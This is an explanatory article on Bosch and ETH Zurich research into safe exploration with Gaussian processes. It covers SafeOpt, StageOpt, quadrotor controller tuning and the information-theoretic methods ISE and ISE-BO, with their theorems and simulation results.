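# Felix Berkenkamp's research at Bosch on information-theoretic safe exploration

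## Safe exploration before the Bosch papers (2015 to 2021)

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial which of a machine's settings respect a safety limit, without trying any that break it. Felix Berkenkamp has worked on this problem since at least 2015, first at ETH Zurich and later at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. The Bosch work aimed to improve on a family of methods that appeared between 2015 and 2018, one of which Berkenkamp had already adapted to flying robots.

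A simple controller can make a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, move one metre to the side and hold its position there. It computes the drone's tilt using two numbers, called gains, one of which multiplies the remaining distance and the other the current speed. Some pairs of gains make the flight slow and sloppy, and others make the drone unstable, so that it crashes. The best pair could be calculated from an exact model of the drone, but the on-board software of a commercial drone is often proprietary, with unknown time delays. Engineers therefore tune the gains on the real drone, which a bad guess can destroy.

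In general, a setting x is a list of numbers (here the two gains), and the safety constraint is a function f with f(x) ≥ 0 for safe settings and f(x) < 0 for unsafe ones. For a drone in a room, f might be the smallest distance to the wall during the flight, minus a margin. The engineer doesn't know f beforehand. A trial at x measures f(x) with some noise, and every trial must be safe. To begin, the engineer needs a safe seed, which is a setting already known to be safe, for example from a simulation or from experience with similar machines, though it may perform badly. The engineer must also assume some regularity in f, because otherwise a good result at one setting would carry no information about nearby settings.

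### Gaussian processes and the safe set

The methods of this family express that assumption through a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions. A GP treats the values of f at any finite number of settings as jointly Gaussian, and its kernel k(x, x′) fixes the covariance between the values at two settings. With most kernels in use the covariance is high for neighbours and fades with distance, at a rate that a length-scale controls. After some trials with results y, and with a prior mean of zero, the model gives every setting a mean and a variance:

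μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The matrix K contains the kernel values between the tested settings, and the vector k(x) contains those between x and each tested setting. I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of the noise. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance depends only on where the trials took place and is small close to them.

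The confidence interval at x runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β is the confidence multiplier. The safe set consists of the safe seed and all settings whose confidence interval has a lower end of at least zero.

Suppose, for example, that the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and β = 2, and that a single trial at the seed returned the value 1. A setting whose kernel value with the seed is 0.95 has a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Its lower bound is 0.29, so it passes the test. A setting further away, with a kernel value of 0.8, has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.61. Its lower bound is −0.42, so it fails even though its mean is well above zero. With the common squared-exponential kernel, the two settings are about one third and two thirds of a length-scale from the seed. If all three points lie in a line and the engineer now tries the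 nearer setting and again measures 1, the lower bound of the farther one rises to 0.40 and it joins the safe set. Exploration proceeds in such steps. The reachable safe set contains the settings that can be reached this way from the seed without an unsafe trial, which excludes a second safe region on the far side of a dangerous one.

If β is chosen suitably and f is regular enough, as measured by the kernel, then with probability at least 1 − δ the intervals contain f at all settings and after all trials, where δ is the accepted failure probability. Any rule that tests only settings in the safe set has this guarantee, so the methods differ mainly in which safe setting they test next.

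### Choosing the next trial

Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, explored by testing the safe setting where the model is most uncertain. They measured uncertainty by differential entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian, entropy depends only on the variance and grows with it, so the rule picks the safe setting with the largest σ(x). They proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on holding an inverted pendulum upright. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, objected that the rule wastes trials on learning the entire function, including regions deep inside the safe set that don't affect where the set ends.

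SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced in the same year, restricts the choice. It also has a second aim, which is to find the best safe setting. In the original version one function serves for both purposes: the algorithm maximises a reward and must never test a setting whose reward falls below a threshold (zero, in what follows). It works on a finite list of settings, in practice a grid, and needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the function can change per unit of distance. Each round has five steps:

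1. Compute the confidence interval of every setting and intersect it with the interval from the round before, so that intervals can only shrink.
2. Enlarge the safe set. If a safe setting x has lower bound l(x), every setting x′ with l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 joins the set, where d is the distance between the two.
3. Find the expanders. These are the safe settings x, with upper bound u(x), for which at least one setting x′ outside the set satisfies u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.
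4. Find the possible maximisers, the safe settings whose upper bound reaches at least the highest lower bound in the safe set.
5. Among expanders and possible maximisers, test the setting with the widest interval and update the GP.

Suppose L is 2. A setting with a lower bound of 0.1 certifies everything within a distance of 0.05. If its upper bound is 0.3, a measurement as high as that bound could certify everything within 0.15, so the setting counts as an expander if any uncertified setting lies within that distance. Settings deep inside the safe set are too far from any uncertified setting to be expanders, so SafeOpt tests them only when they might be the best.

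Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the algorithm ends up within ε of the best reward in the reachable safe set. The smallest number of trials t that satisfies t/(β²γ) ≥ C(|R| + 1)/ε² is sufficient. Here γ is the most information that t trials can give about the function, C is a constant that depends on the noise, and |R| is the number of reachable settings on the list. Oddly, a finer grid on the same machine makes the bound worse, because it increases |R|.

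In simulations on a 50 × 50 grid, SafeOpt did better on average than a simpler rule that always tests the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it did not test poor settings at the edge of the safe set, beyond which better ones lay. On recorded data (film ratings, and muscle responses of rats to spinal stimulation), SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe choices.

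Three years later Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) separated the two aims in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first tests only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time, until the uncertainty among them drops below a tolerance. It then searches the safe set for the best setting with a standard optimiser. This helps when safety and performance have different scales, because SafeOpt directly compares the widths of their confidence intervals. It also helps when the two are measured differently. For example, a patient can report only on comfort during the first stage. On simulated problems StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

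The clinical test in the same paper is the most demanding in this early literature. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode on a tetraplegic patient's spinal cord, in an attempt to restore grip. None of the patterns was unsafe, and after about 400 iterations the results were better than those from the physicians' best choice. However, the test involved only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's responses stay the same throughout, although rehabilitation is meant to change them.

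### Berkenkamp's drone experiments

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) applied SafeOpt to a real robot for the first time in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, a paper for the 2016 robotics conference ICRA. They tuned two controller gains for a one-metre step, using a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 under an overhead camera system. The search covered a grid of 10,000 gain pairs, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1. The team deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to cause a crash. The seed, (−0.4, −0.4), was stable but performed poorly, and a trial counted as safe if the drone did not perform markedly worse than with the seed.

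The first trials stayed close to the seed, the next were more widely spaced, and the last clustered around the best pair. After 30 trials the drone moved quickly and smoothly, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. An optimiser without a safety rule would have started at (0.1, 0.1), where the GP was most uncertain and the controller is unstable.

For this experiment the team removed the Lipschitz constant L. Sui and colleagues had already remarked that in practice the GP's lower bound alone can certify a setting as safe, but their definition of an expander still contained L. Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced that definition. For each safe setting, their algorithm adds an imaginary noiseless result at the upper end of the confidence interval, recomputes the GP, and counts the settings outside the safe set that would now be certified as safe. If the count is above zero, the setting is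 an expander. In the calculation above, an imaginary result at the nearer setting would raise the lower bound of the farther one from −0.42 to about 1.6, so the nearer setting is an expander.

Recomputing the GP for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so the team went through the candidates in order of decreasing uncertainty and stopped at the first expander. This change keeps the safety guarantee but makes it difficult to prove that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach.

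The 2016 paper, whose journal version appeared in 2021, extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints separate from performance. A setting has to pass the test for each constraint, and the algorithm picks the trial with the widest interval across performance and all constraints. In one experiment, the team tuned a more sophisticated controller to follow its target as closely as possible and at first defined safety by tracking error alone. Because that measure favours aggressive flying, the algorithm moved to increasingly aggressive settings, which amplified the measurement noise, and the team aborted the run after a serious crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity. With that limit, the algorithm turned to settings with stronger damping and stopped expanding before it violated either constraint. The crash resulted from choosing the wrong constraint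 rather than from a failure of the statistics, since the guarantee covers only the quantity the engineer specifies.

Berkenkamp wrote both papers at ETH Zurich, in the same research group as Andreas Krause, and by 2022 he was publishing from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. His co-authors there were Alessandro Bottero, Carlos Luis, Julia Vinogradska and Jan Peters, but not Krause. Bottero, the first author of the team's two main papers, joined Peters's group in April 2021 for a doctorate in collaboration with Bosch, according to TU Darmstadt's page *Alessandro Giacomo Bottero*. On Bosch's page *Felix Berkenkamp*, Berkenkamp describes his interest as "using uncertainty information in reinforcement learning to make better decisions", so that a system needs less data and respects constraints while it is still learning. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward.) Patent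 Leaderboard's page *Felix Berkenkamp* lists four Bosch patents naming him as an inventor, including one on setting the parameters of a driving-dynamics control system for vehicles.

### The Lipschitz constant and the grid

The Bosch team addressed two problems with these methods. One was the Lipschitz constant L, which engineers can rarely derive from what they know about a machine. If L is too small, step 2 of SafeOpt certifies settings that are too far away, some of which may be unsafe. If L is too large, each trial certifies almost no settings.

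The value of L matters even when the GP alone certifies safety and L is used only to pick the expanders. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* with the function f(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05. It rises steeply to the left and falls towards 0.05 on the right, so every setting is safe, but those on the right are hard to certify. With a small L, StageOpt's rule classed almost every setting as an expander and wasted trials on the easy left side. With a large L, the set of expanders could become empty as soon as the GP's mean came near the threshold, and exploration stalled. Berkenkamp's rule doesn't require choosing L, but it has to count newly certified settings, so it needs a finite list of settings.

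The other difficulty was the size of that list. For their comparisons in two dimensions, Bottero and colleagues gave StageOpt a grid of 700 points per dimension, or 490,000 settings. The same spacing gives 343 million settings in three dimensions and about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ in five. Storing one eight-byte number for each setting in the five-dimensional grid would take more than a petabyte. The algorithm also has to go through the whole list again after every trial.

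A coarser grid does not solve the problem, because the safe set never grows beyond the seed if neighbouring grid points lie further apart than a trial can certify. In the calculation above, one trial certified a setting a third of a length-scale away but not one at two thirds. The two-dimensional comparison used a square of side 5 and a length-scale of 0.1, so a grid with 20 points per side would have left gaps of about 2.6 length-scales.

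Researchers tried to avoid the grid. In 2017 Rikky Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and others replaced it with a swarm of moving candidate points, but lost any guarantee about exploration. In 2019 Johannes Kirschner and colleagues searched within low-dimensional slices of the space, such as a single line. Bottero and colleagues put the practical limit of SafeOpt-like methods at about three dimensions, and wanted a rule that works on continuous settings and depends only on the GP.

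## Choosing tests by what they reveal about safety (2022)

Bottero and colleagues called their rule Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE). ISE tests the safe setting whose result should reveal the most about whether some other setting is safe. Earlier methods chose trials by how uncertain the value of f was, which the team considered only a proxy. If the GP predicts that f is 10, give or take 2, the setting is almost certainly safe, so measuring f more precisely there would reveal little about where the safe region ends.

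The idea came from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probability model such as a GP to find the best setting of an unknown function. Philipp Hennig and Christian Schuler in 2012, and Zi Wang and Stefanie Jegelka in 2017, chose trials by how much information they give about the optimum. The Bosch team applied the same reasoning to the safety limit.

### Measuring doubt about safety

For any setting z, let Ψ(z) be 1 if f(z) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The GP gives a probability p that z is unsafe:

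p = Φ(−r), with r = μ(z)/σ(z)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and r is the number of standard deviations by which the mean at z lies above the threshold. The entropy of Ψ(z) measures how much doubt remains:

H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is highest at r = 0, where z is as likely to be safe as unsafe. There it equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is one bit (a nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm). It falls towards zero as z becomes clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Unlike the entropy that Schreiter and colleagues used, it also depends on the mean, so a setting with a large σ and a much larger μ contributes almost nothing.

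The mutual information between a trial at x and the safety of z is the expected drop in this entropy:

I(x; z) = H(z) − E[H(z) after a result y at x]

The average weights each possible result y at x by its probability under the GP. I(x; z) is close to zero if it is already clear whether z is safe, or if f(x) and f(z) are only weakly correlated.

With the exact entropy this average has no closed form, and a computer would have to integrate numerically for every pair of x and z that it considers. The team noticed that H, plotted against r, looks very much like a Gaussian bell curve. They therefore replaced it with the bell curve that has the same height and the same curvature at r = 0:

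H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−r²/(π ln 2))

The approximation is close to the exact entropy. At r = 1 the exact value is 0.437 and the approximation gives 0.438. The two values are 0.109 and 0.110 at r = 2, and 0.0103 and 0.0111 at r = 3.

The approximation makes the average easy to compute. The GP's variance depends only on where trials take place, so the variance that z will have after a trial at x is known beforehand. Only the new mean at z is open, and before the trial it has a Gaussian distribution. The average of a bell curve over a Gaussian has an exact formula. Let q be the share of the variance at z that the trial would remove:

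q = ρ² · σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + s²)

Here ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(z) under the current GP, and s² is the noise variance. The closed form, Lemma 1 of the paper, is then

I(x; z) ≈ ln 2 · [exp(−c₁r²) − √((1 − q)/(1 + c₂q)) · exp(−c₁r²/(1 + c₂q))]

with c₁ = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459 and c₂ = 2c₁ − 1 ≈ −0.082. The first term in the brackets stands for the doubt about z now, the second for the doubt that should remain after the trial. The team proved that the whole expression grows with q and shrinks as the mean at z moves away from the threshold in either direction.

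### A worked example

Suppose the noise variance is 0.05 and the mean at an untested setting z lies exactly on the threshold, so r = 0 and uncertainty about whether z is safe is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. The engineer can choose between two safe settings, A and B. At A, the GP's variance is 0.5 and the correlation with z is 0.8. At B, the variance is higher, 0.9, but the correlation with z is only 0.3. The mean at B is three standard deviations above the threshold.

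| Trial | Question it bears on | Noise variance | Share of variance removed (q) | Expected information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is z safe? | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.234 |
| B | Is z safe? | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.028 |
| B | Is B itself safe? | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.009 |
| A, noisier | Is z safe? | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.114 |

A rule that samples by variance selects B. ISE selects A, which should remove about a third of the uncertainty about z, compared with 4% for B. A trial at B would determine the value of f there almost completely but yield only 0.009 nats of information about whether B is safe, because little uncertainty about its safety remains. SafeOpt can also reject B, but only by using a Lipschitz constant to classify B as too far from the edge of the safe set.

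The last row of the table shows that the yield drops by about half if measurements at A have a noise variance of 0.5 instead of 0.05. This matters when the noise is heteroskedastic, meaning that its size differs between settings. ISE selects the candidate with the less noisy measurement if two are otherwise equal. A rule based on variance scores both at 0.5, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

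### Searching over x and z together

In each round ISE looks for the pair with the highest expected information. The trial x must lie in the safe set, while z may lie anywhere:

next trial = arg max over x in the safe set of [max over z of I(x; z)]

This removes the need for a grid. The closed form contains only the GP's means, variances and correlations, which can be calculated at any point of a continuous space. Checking whether x is in the safe set takes a single calculation of the lower bound at x. The team searched by gradient ascent, moving x and z uphill in small steps from several starting points.

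The rule also does not need a Lipschitz constant. SafeOpt and StageOpt need one to decide which safe settings count as expanders, a category ISE does not have. The kernel determines how strongly f(x) and f(z) are related, and settings deep inside the safe set score low without a rule to exclude them. The engineer still has to choose the kernel and its length-scale.

The method could instead maximise the average information over all z, rather than the information about the best single z, but that average involves another integral without a closed form. The team argued that the two choices should rarely differ much, because with a smooth kernel a trial that gives a lot of information about one z also gives a lot about its neighbours.

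The drawback of the joint search is its size, since it covers x and z at once. For a machine with five parameters, it takes place in ten dimensions. The function it maximizes also has many local peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one of the lower ones. This doesn't endanger the machine, since x still comes from the safe set, but it makes the trial less informative than it could have been.

### What Theorem 1 proves

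Like every method in this family, ISE is safe because of how it restricts its trials. Theorem 1 is about how well it explores. Suppose that from some trial onwards the safe set stops growing and the GP's mean inside it stays within fixed bounds ±M. Then for every ε > 0, the GP's variance is at most ε everywhere in the safe set after finitely many further trials.

The proof uses the fact that z can be any setting, including x. If a safe setting's variance stayed above ε forever, the expected information from a trial there about that setting's safety would never fall below some fixed amount. ISE always chooses the most informative trial, so every trial it ran would have to match that amount. But a trial's expected information is at most ln 2 · σ²(x)/s², and for the usual kernels the variances of the tested settings can't stay high indefinitely, because the total information that n trials can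 give grows more slowly than n. ISE must therefore eventually test the neglected setting.

The theorem shows that the uncertainty eventually vanishes, but the number of trials it gives is of little practical use. With s² = 0.05 and M = 1, the formula gives about 1,600 times γ trials to bring the variance down to 0.1, where γ is the most information that many trials can provide. For a variance of 0.01, the factor multiplying γ exceeds 10²¹.

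The theorem's more important limit is that it does not show the safe set growing to fill the whole reachable safe set. It shows only that ISE will not leave a region uncertain forever if learning more about it might enlarge the safe set, and it allows for a safe set that never stops growing. The team nevertheless wrote in their conclusion of reducing uncertainty "in the largest reachable safe set", which is more than they had proved. They were more careful in the theoretical section, where they left a convergence result like that of Sui and colleagues to future work. Bottero, Luis and colleagues called the 2022 analysis "partial" in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and supplied the stronger proof there.

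### Experiments in one to three dimensions

All experiments in the 2022 paper were computer simulations, with β fixed at 2. In the largest comparison, the team drew 100 random functions from a two-dimensional GP, so that the theory's assumptions held, and ran each method for 100 trials per function. They compared ISE with the exploration stage of StageOpt, using Lipschitz constants of 0, 1, 5 and 10, and with the rule from Berkenkamp's drone work, which finds expanders by adding an imaginary result to the GP. To make the comparison fair, the team had StageOpt certify settings using the GP's lower bound, as ISE does, so the methods differed only in which safe setting they tested next.

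ISE enlarged the safe set faster than the best StageOpt variant, and StageOpt's results depended heavily on the Lipschitz constant L. The curves for L = 0 and L = 1 coincided. With L = 0, every safe setting counts as an expander as long as any uncertified setting remains, so StageOpt samples by variance. However, ISE only matched Berkenkamp's earlier rule, which doesn't require choosing a Lipschitz constant either, so the main advantage of ISE on this problem is that it doesn't need a grid.

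Unsafe trials were rare for all methods. They averaged 0.04% per run for ISE, and for StageOpt 0.01% at L = 0, 0.03% at L = 1, and 0.05% at both L = 5 and L = 10. The standard deviations between runs, from 0.12 to 0.25 percentage points, are much larger than the differences between methods, so these averages are not evidence that any method is safer.

The functions in this comparison varied quickly, with a length-scale of 0.1, so the square was 50 length-scales wide and far too large for 100 trials to cover. To test whether ISE eventually reaches everything it can, the team repeated the experiment with a length-scale of 1.6. They determined each function's reachable safe set by repeatedly testing the most uncertain safe setting until the uncertainty was below the noise. ISE and StageOpt's exploration both found this same set. Theorem 1 leaves open whether ISE finds the whole reachable safe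 set, and this result supports that it does, at least for smooth functions in two dimensions.

On the curve f(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05, ISE started from a seed at x = 0 and kept testing near the edge of the safe set. StageOpt performs worse on this curve if its constant is too small or too large.

The team then tested ISE on two standard control problems from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for learning algorithms. In the first, a controller with two gains must keep a pendulum upright, and a pair of gains is safe if the pendulum never swings faster than 0.5 radians per second during 400 time steps. In the run illustrated in the paper, ISE tested gains close to the edge of the safe set and had certified the full set of safe gains after 50 trials.

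In the second problem, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, and the controller has three gains. A setting of these gains is safe if the pole never tilts by more than 0.28 radians in 200 steps. Over 100 runs, ISE and StageOpt both certified the entire safe set, and they needed a similar number of trials to do so.

The cart-pole runs also had far more unsafe trials, on average 5.5% for ISE and 5.0% for StageOpt. A setting that only just passes the test at β = 2 should have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and one that passes by a wider margin should have a lower chance, so a rate of 5% is higher than the GP would predict. The most likely explanation is that the GP fitted the simulated cart less well than it fitted functions drawn from a GP. This would affect both methods, because they relied on the same kind of model and the choice of the next trial can't correct a poor fit.

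### Five to ten dimensions

For problems with more parameters, the team borrowed the approach of LineBO, an algorithm from ETH Zurich and the Paul Scherrer Institute. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues proposed it in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019). LineBO draws a line through the best setting found so far, for instance in a random direction, looks for better settings only along that line, and then draws the next one. Searching even a fine grid along a line takes little computation. A single GP covers the whole space, so results from one line also inform predictions on the others. In a ten-dimensional test, LineBO took about a tenth as much computing time per step as an ordinary full search.

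For safe tuning, Kirschner and colleagues ran SafeOpt on each line. They used LineBO to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which accelerates electrons to produce short X-ray pulses. In a test with a safety constraint, the safe version kept the pulse energy above the required minimum. However, searching along straight lines can miss safe settings. If the safe set is U-shaped, a line from one arm to the other crosses unsafe settings, so the method may fail where SafeOpt would follow the bend.

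Bottero and colleagues drew several random lines in each round and searched for the most informative trial only along them. They presented the experiment in five dimensions as evidence that ISE works in spaces that are difficult for SafeOpt-like methods. The function consisted of three bumps of different heights, shifted down by 0.2 so that the regions far from the bumps were unsafe. ISE certified a steadily growing part of the true safe set. But according to the paper's appendix, this experiment also used random lines, so it doesn't show that the full search over x and z, which would have had ten dimensions, works.

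The last experiment, in nine and ten dimensions, added heteroskedastic noise. The function has a low bump at the safe seed. On each side of it along the first coordinate, there is a higher bump at a distance of 2.7 and the highest at a distance of 6, so a method has to move outwards from bump to bump to find the best setting. The two sides mirror each other except for the noise, whose variance is 0.05 on one side and 0.5 on the other. After every ten trials, the team looked for the best setting within the current safe set and recorded how far it fell short of the true optimum. They averaged this shortfall over 70 runs.

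In nine and ten dimensions, ISE came closer to the optimum in the same number of trials than StageOpt's exploration or Berkenkamp's rule, which it had merely matched in two dimensions. The rules based on variance stayed in a smaller region around the seed. ISE, which takes the noise into account, certified settings further out, where the function is highest.

This is the clearest advantage in the paper, and the experiment's design favours it. ISE can choose the less noisy side only if it has the noise level for each setting, and here it had those levels from the start. The function never falls below 0.2, so no setting is unsafe. The experiment therefore measures how fast the methods can certify new settings as safe, but does not measure how well they avoid unsafe ones in nine or ten dimensions.

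## From finding safe settings to finding the best one (2024 to 2026)

ISE maps the safe settings regardless of how well the machine performs at them, but an engineer tuning a controller usually needs only the best one. In 2022 Bottero and colleagues left the search for the best setting to a separate optimiser. This can waste trials because ISE keeps testing near the edge of the safe set until the set stops growing, then tests there until the uncertainty is very low, and only then moves to the interior, where the best setting may lie.

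In 2024 Bottero and colleagues presented ISE-BO, which searches for the best safe setting while enlarging the safe set. They published the final article in 2026 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (volume 27, number 145). The theorems and numbers that follow come from the 2024 preprint.

### Why an optimiser gets stuck

The objective g is the performance that the engineer wants to maximise, and f is still the safety constraint. Each trial now measures both. A simple approach would be to restrict an ordinary optimiser to the safe set.

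The team tried this with Max-value Entropy Search (MES), the method of Wang and Jegelka that had helped to inspire ISE. MES tests the setting whose result should reveal the most about g*, the best achievable value of the objective. Let t be the number of standard deviations by which g* exceeds the GP's mean for g at x. The expected information is then

MES(x) = average over g* of [t·φ(t)/(2Φ(t)) − ln Φ(t)]

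where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ has the same meaning as before. Since g* is unknown, the computer draws plausible values for it and averages over them. A setting with t = 0 yields 0.693 nats, one with t = 1 yields 0.317, and one with t = 3 only 0.008. MES therefore prefers settings whose mean is close to the presumed best value or whose uncertainty is large enough to reach it.

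In the preprint's one-dimensional example, the initial safe set is an interval, and the best safe setting lies beyond its right end. Within the interval, g looks promising on the left and is clearly poor on the right, so MES concentrates its trials on the left. A trial at the right end could certify more settings as safe in the direction of the optimum, but MES gives it almost no value because the right end itself is almost certainly not the best setting. As a result, MES never finds the optimum, however long it runs.

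### Taking the larger of two gains

ISE-BO calculates both kinds of information for each safe setting and uses the larger:

next trial = arg max over x in the safe set of max{ISE(x), MES(x)}

ISE(x) is the most information a trial at x can give about the safety of any single setting z. Both quantities are in nats, and neither exceeds ln 2 if the presumed best value is above the GP's mean.

In the earlier worked example, a trial at setting A yielded 0.234 nats about whether z is safe. Suppose another safe setting, C, has t = 1, so a trial there would yield 0.317 nats about the best value. ISE-BO tests C first because it offers more information. Suppose also that the GP's variance at C was 0.5 and the noise variance is 0.05. If the result matches the prediction, t rises to 3.3 and a second trial at C would yield only about 0.003 nats, so ISE-BO tests A next. The team's illustrated run alternates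 in this way between trials that extend the safe set and trials that narrow down the optimum.

According to the team, the comparison works best when f and g share a scale. Changing the units would do no harm if the GP's variance and the noise level changed to match. But in the experiments with separate objectives and constraints, the team used the same prior variance and noise level for both functions. With these shared settings, a constraint whose values span only a few hundredths would seem to lie near the threshold everywhere, and exploration would take up most of the trials. Engineers who use the method should therefore rescale the two measurements first or fit each GP separately.

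### What counts as reachable

A safe method can guarantee finding the best setting only within the reachable safe set, so the strength of the guarantee depends on exactly how that set is defined.

SafeOpt's definition repeats the algorithm's Lipschitz step until nothing more joins the set, with the true f(x) minus a remaining measurement error ε in place of the lower bound. Bottero and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with the GP itself. Their definition has three steps:

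1. Take a set S of settings, at first only the safe seed x₀. Consider every GP with the chosen kernel, whatever its data, whose confidence intervals contain the true f everywhere and whose uncertainty βσ is at most ε throughout S.
2. Let R(S) contain the settings that all of these GPs certify as safe.
3. Apply R again to the result, and so on without end. The limit is the reachable safe set, S_ε(x₀).

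This target is cautious because all such GPs must agree, and an actual run may certify more. Lowering ε admits fewer GPs, so the set can grow but not shrink.

The two definitions can contain different regions. If SafeOpt's rule certifies x′ from x, it also certifies every point on the line between them, so it cannot certify x′ from x if any point on that line is unsafe. A GP has no such restriction if its kernel relates distant settings, for instance because the function repeats itself. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) tested this on a wave-like function with three safe bumps, two of them known at the start. Within 100 trials, their own GP-based method found the third bump and SafeOpt did not. Such jumps are much harder with the more common kernels, whose correlations fade with distance.

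### The two convergence theorems

Theorem 1 concerns exploration by ISE alone. Let S_n be the safe set after n trials and N_S the number of settings that are truly safe. With probability at least 1 − δ,

S_n ⊇ S_ε(x₀) for all n ≥ N_S · N_ε

N_ε is the smallest N for which β_N · η⁻¹(Cγ_N/N) ≤ ε. Here η maps the largest variance in the safe set to the least information that ISE's next trial can yield, γ_N is again the most information that N trials can provide, and C depends on the noise.

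The proof divides the run into blocks of N_ε trials. If the safe set doesn't grow during a block, the argument from 2022 shows that the uncertainty within the safe set falls to ε. The current GP is then one of the GPs used to define S_ε(x₀), so the safe set already contains all of S_ε(x₀). If the safe set does grow, it gains at least one setting, so this can happen in at most N_S blocks.

The 2022 theorem showed only that uncertainty vanishes inside a safe set that has stopped growing, and it assumed a bounded mean. The new theorem covers the growth itself and derives the bound on the mean, 2β, from the confidence intervals. It therefore justifies the earlier claim about the largest reachable safe set, with two reservations. First, the proof counts settings, so it works only for a finite list. On a continuous range, N_S is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, although the team offers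 the method for continuous ranges. Second, even a finite list can require very many trials. The team's two-dimensional comparison gave SafeOpt a grid of 22,500 settings. If half of them were safe, the theorem would require at least 11,250 trials even with N_ε = 1, and the team ran 100.

The second reservation is about whether N_ε exists. It does if β is constant, but the safety proof uses a β that grows with the number of trials. For that case the preprint, whose appendix is headed "Proofs - Not polished", gives a plotted example but no general proof. The missing proof matters because the bound on the mean also grows with β, which lowers the amount of information that ISE can guarantee.

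Theorem 2 adds the search for the optimum. It states that the best reachable setting belongs to the safe set after N_S · N_ε trials, and that the GP's standard deviation there is at most ε after (N_S + 1) · N_ε trials. The formula for N_ε is somewhat different in this theorem, which also assumes a finite list.

Moreover, the theorem covers a simplified form of MES. The simplified rule replaces the average over many possible values of g* with a single number v, which must stay above the GP's mean at every safe setting throughout the run. It then scores each setting by 1/t², with v in place of g*. For a single draw of g*, this score and the MES formula have their maximum at the same setting, so the replacement makes no difference within MES. It does matter in ISE-BO, where the score is compared with ISE(x). At t = 1 the simplified score is 1 and the MES gain is 0.317, and at t = 3 they are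 0.111 and 0.008. The rule in the theorem therefore gives more weight to optimisation than the rule the team describes for practical use, and the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the practical rule.

The restriction to a finite list affects only these convergence results. The proof that every trial is safe with high probability also holds on a continuous range.

### How ISE-BO compared with SafeOpt

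All the experiments were simulations. The main measure was how far the best setting tested so far fell short of the best reachable one. As in 2022, all the safe methods used the GP to certify settings as safe.

In the first comparison, the team drew 50 random functions from a GP on a square of side 2, with a length-scale of 0.3, and ran each method for 100 trials. When the same function served as objective and constraint, ISE-BO, SafeOpt and the confined version of MES performed about equally well. In that case, the edge of the safe set was often a promising place to look for the optimum, so MES enlarged the set as a side effect of searching there. When the objective and constraint were drawn independently, ISE-BO and SafeOpt again performed alike, but confined MES did very poorly. An explicit reward for exploration is therefore necessary, though SafeOpt's older version worked as well as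 ISE's.

ISE-BO and SafeOpt made unsafe choices in about 0.1% of trials, confined MES in 0.4% and MES without any safety rule in 38%. The preprint's table lists these rates as 0.001, 0.004 and 0.379 with a percent sign, but they must be fractions, because a single unsafe trial in 50 runs of 100 trials would already be 0.02%, or 0.01% if the table pools both versions of the experiment. The 38% rate is also plausible for functions that are negative over roughly half the square.

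The next test used a single curve as both objective and constraint:

f(x) = e^(−x) + 15e^(−(x−4)²) + 3e^(−(x−7)²) + 18e^(−(x−10)²) + 0.41

The curve rises from the seed at x = 0 to about 11 at the left edge of the range. To the right, it falls to about 0.66 near x = 1.6, then climbs to several peaks, the highest about 18.4 at x = 10. A method has to measure the low stretch very precisely before it can certify that stretch as safe to cross. Over 50 runs, ISE-BO explored the left side first, then crossed the low stretch to the peaks. Confined MES spent most of its trials at the left edge. SafeOpt crossed more slowly if its Lipschitz constant was too low or too high. The curve never falls below zero, so the test gives no evidence about safety.

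In four and six dimensions, the team reused the 2022 function with bumps on two sides of the seed and more noise on one side. They again searched along random lines, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. As in nine and ten dimensions, ISE-BO came closer to the optimum than SafeOpt in the same number of trials. Unconstrained MES found the optimum fastest.

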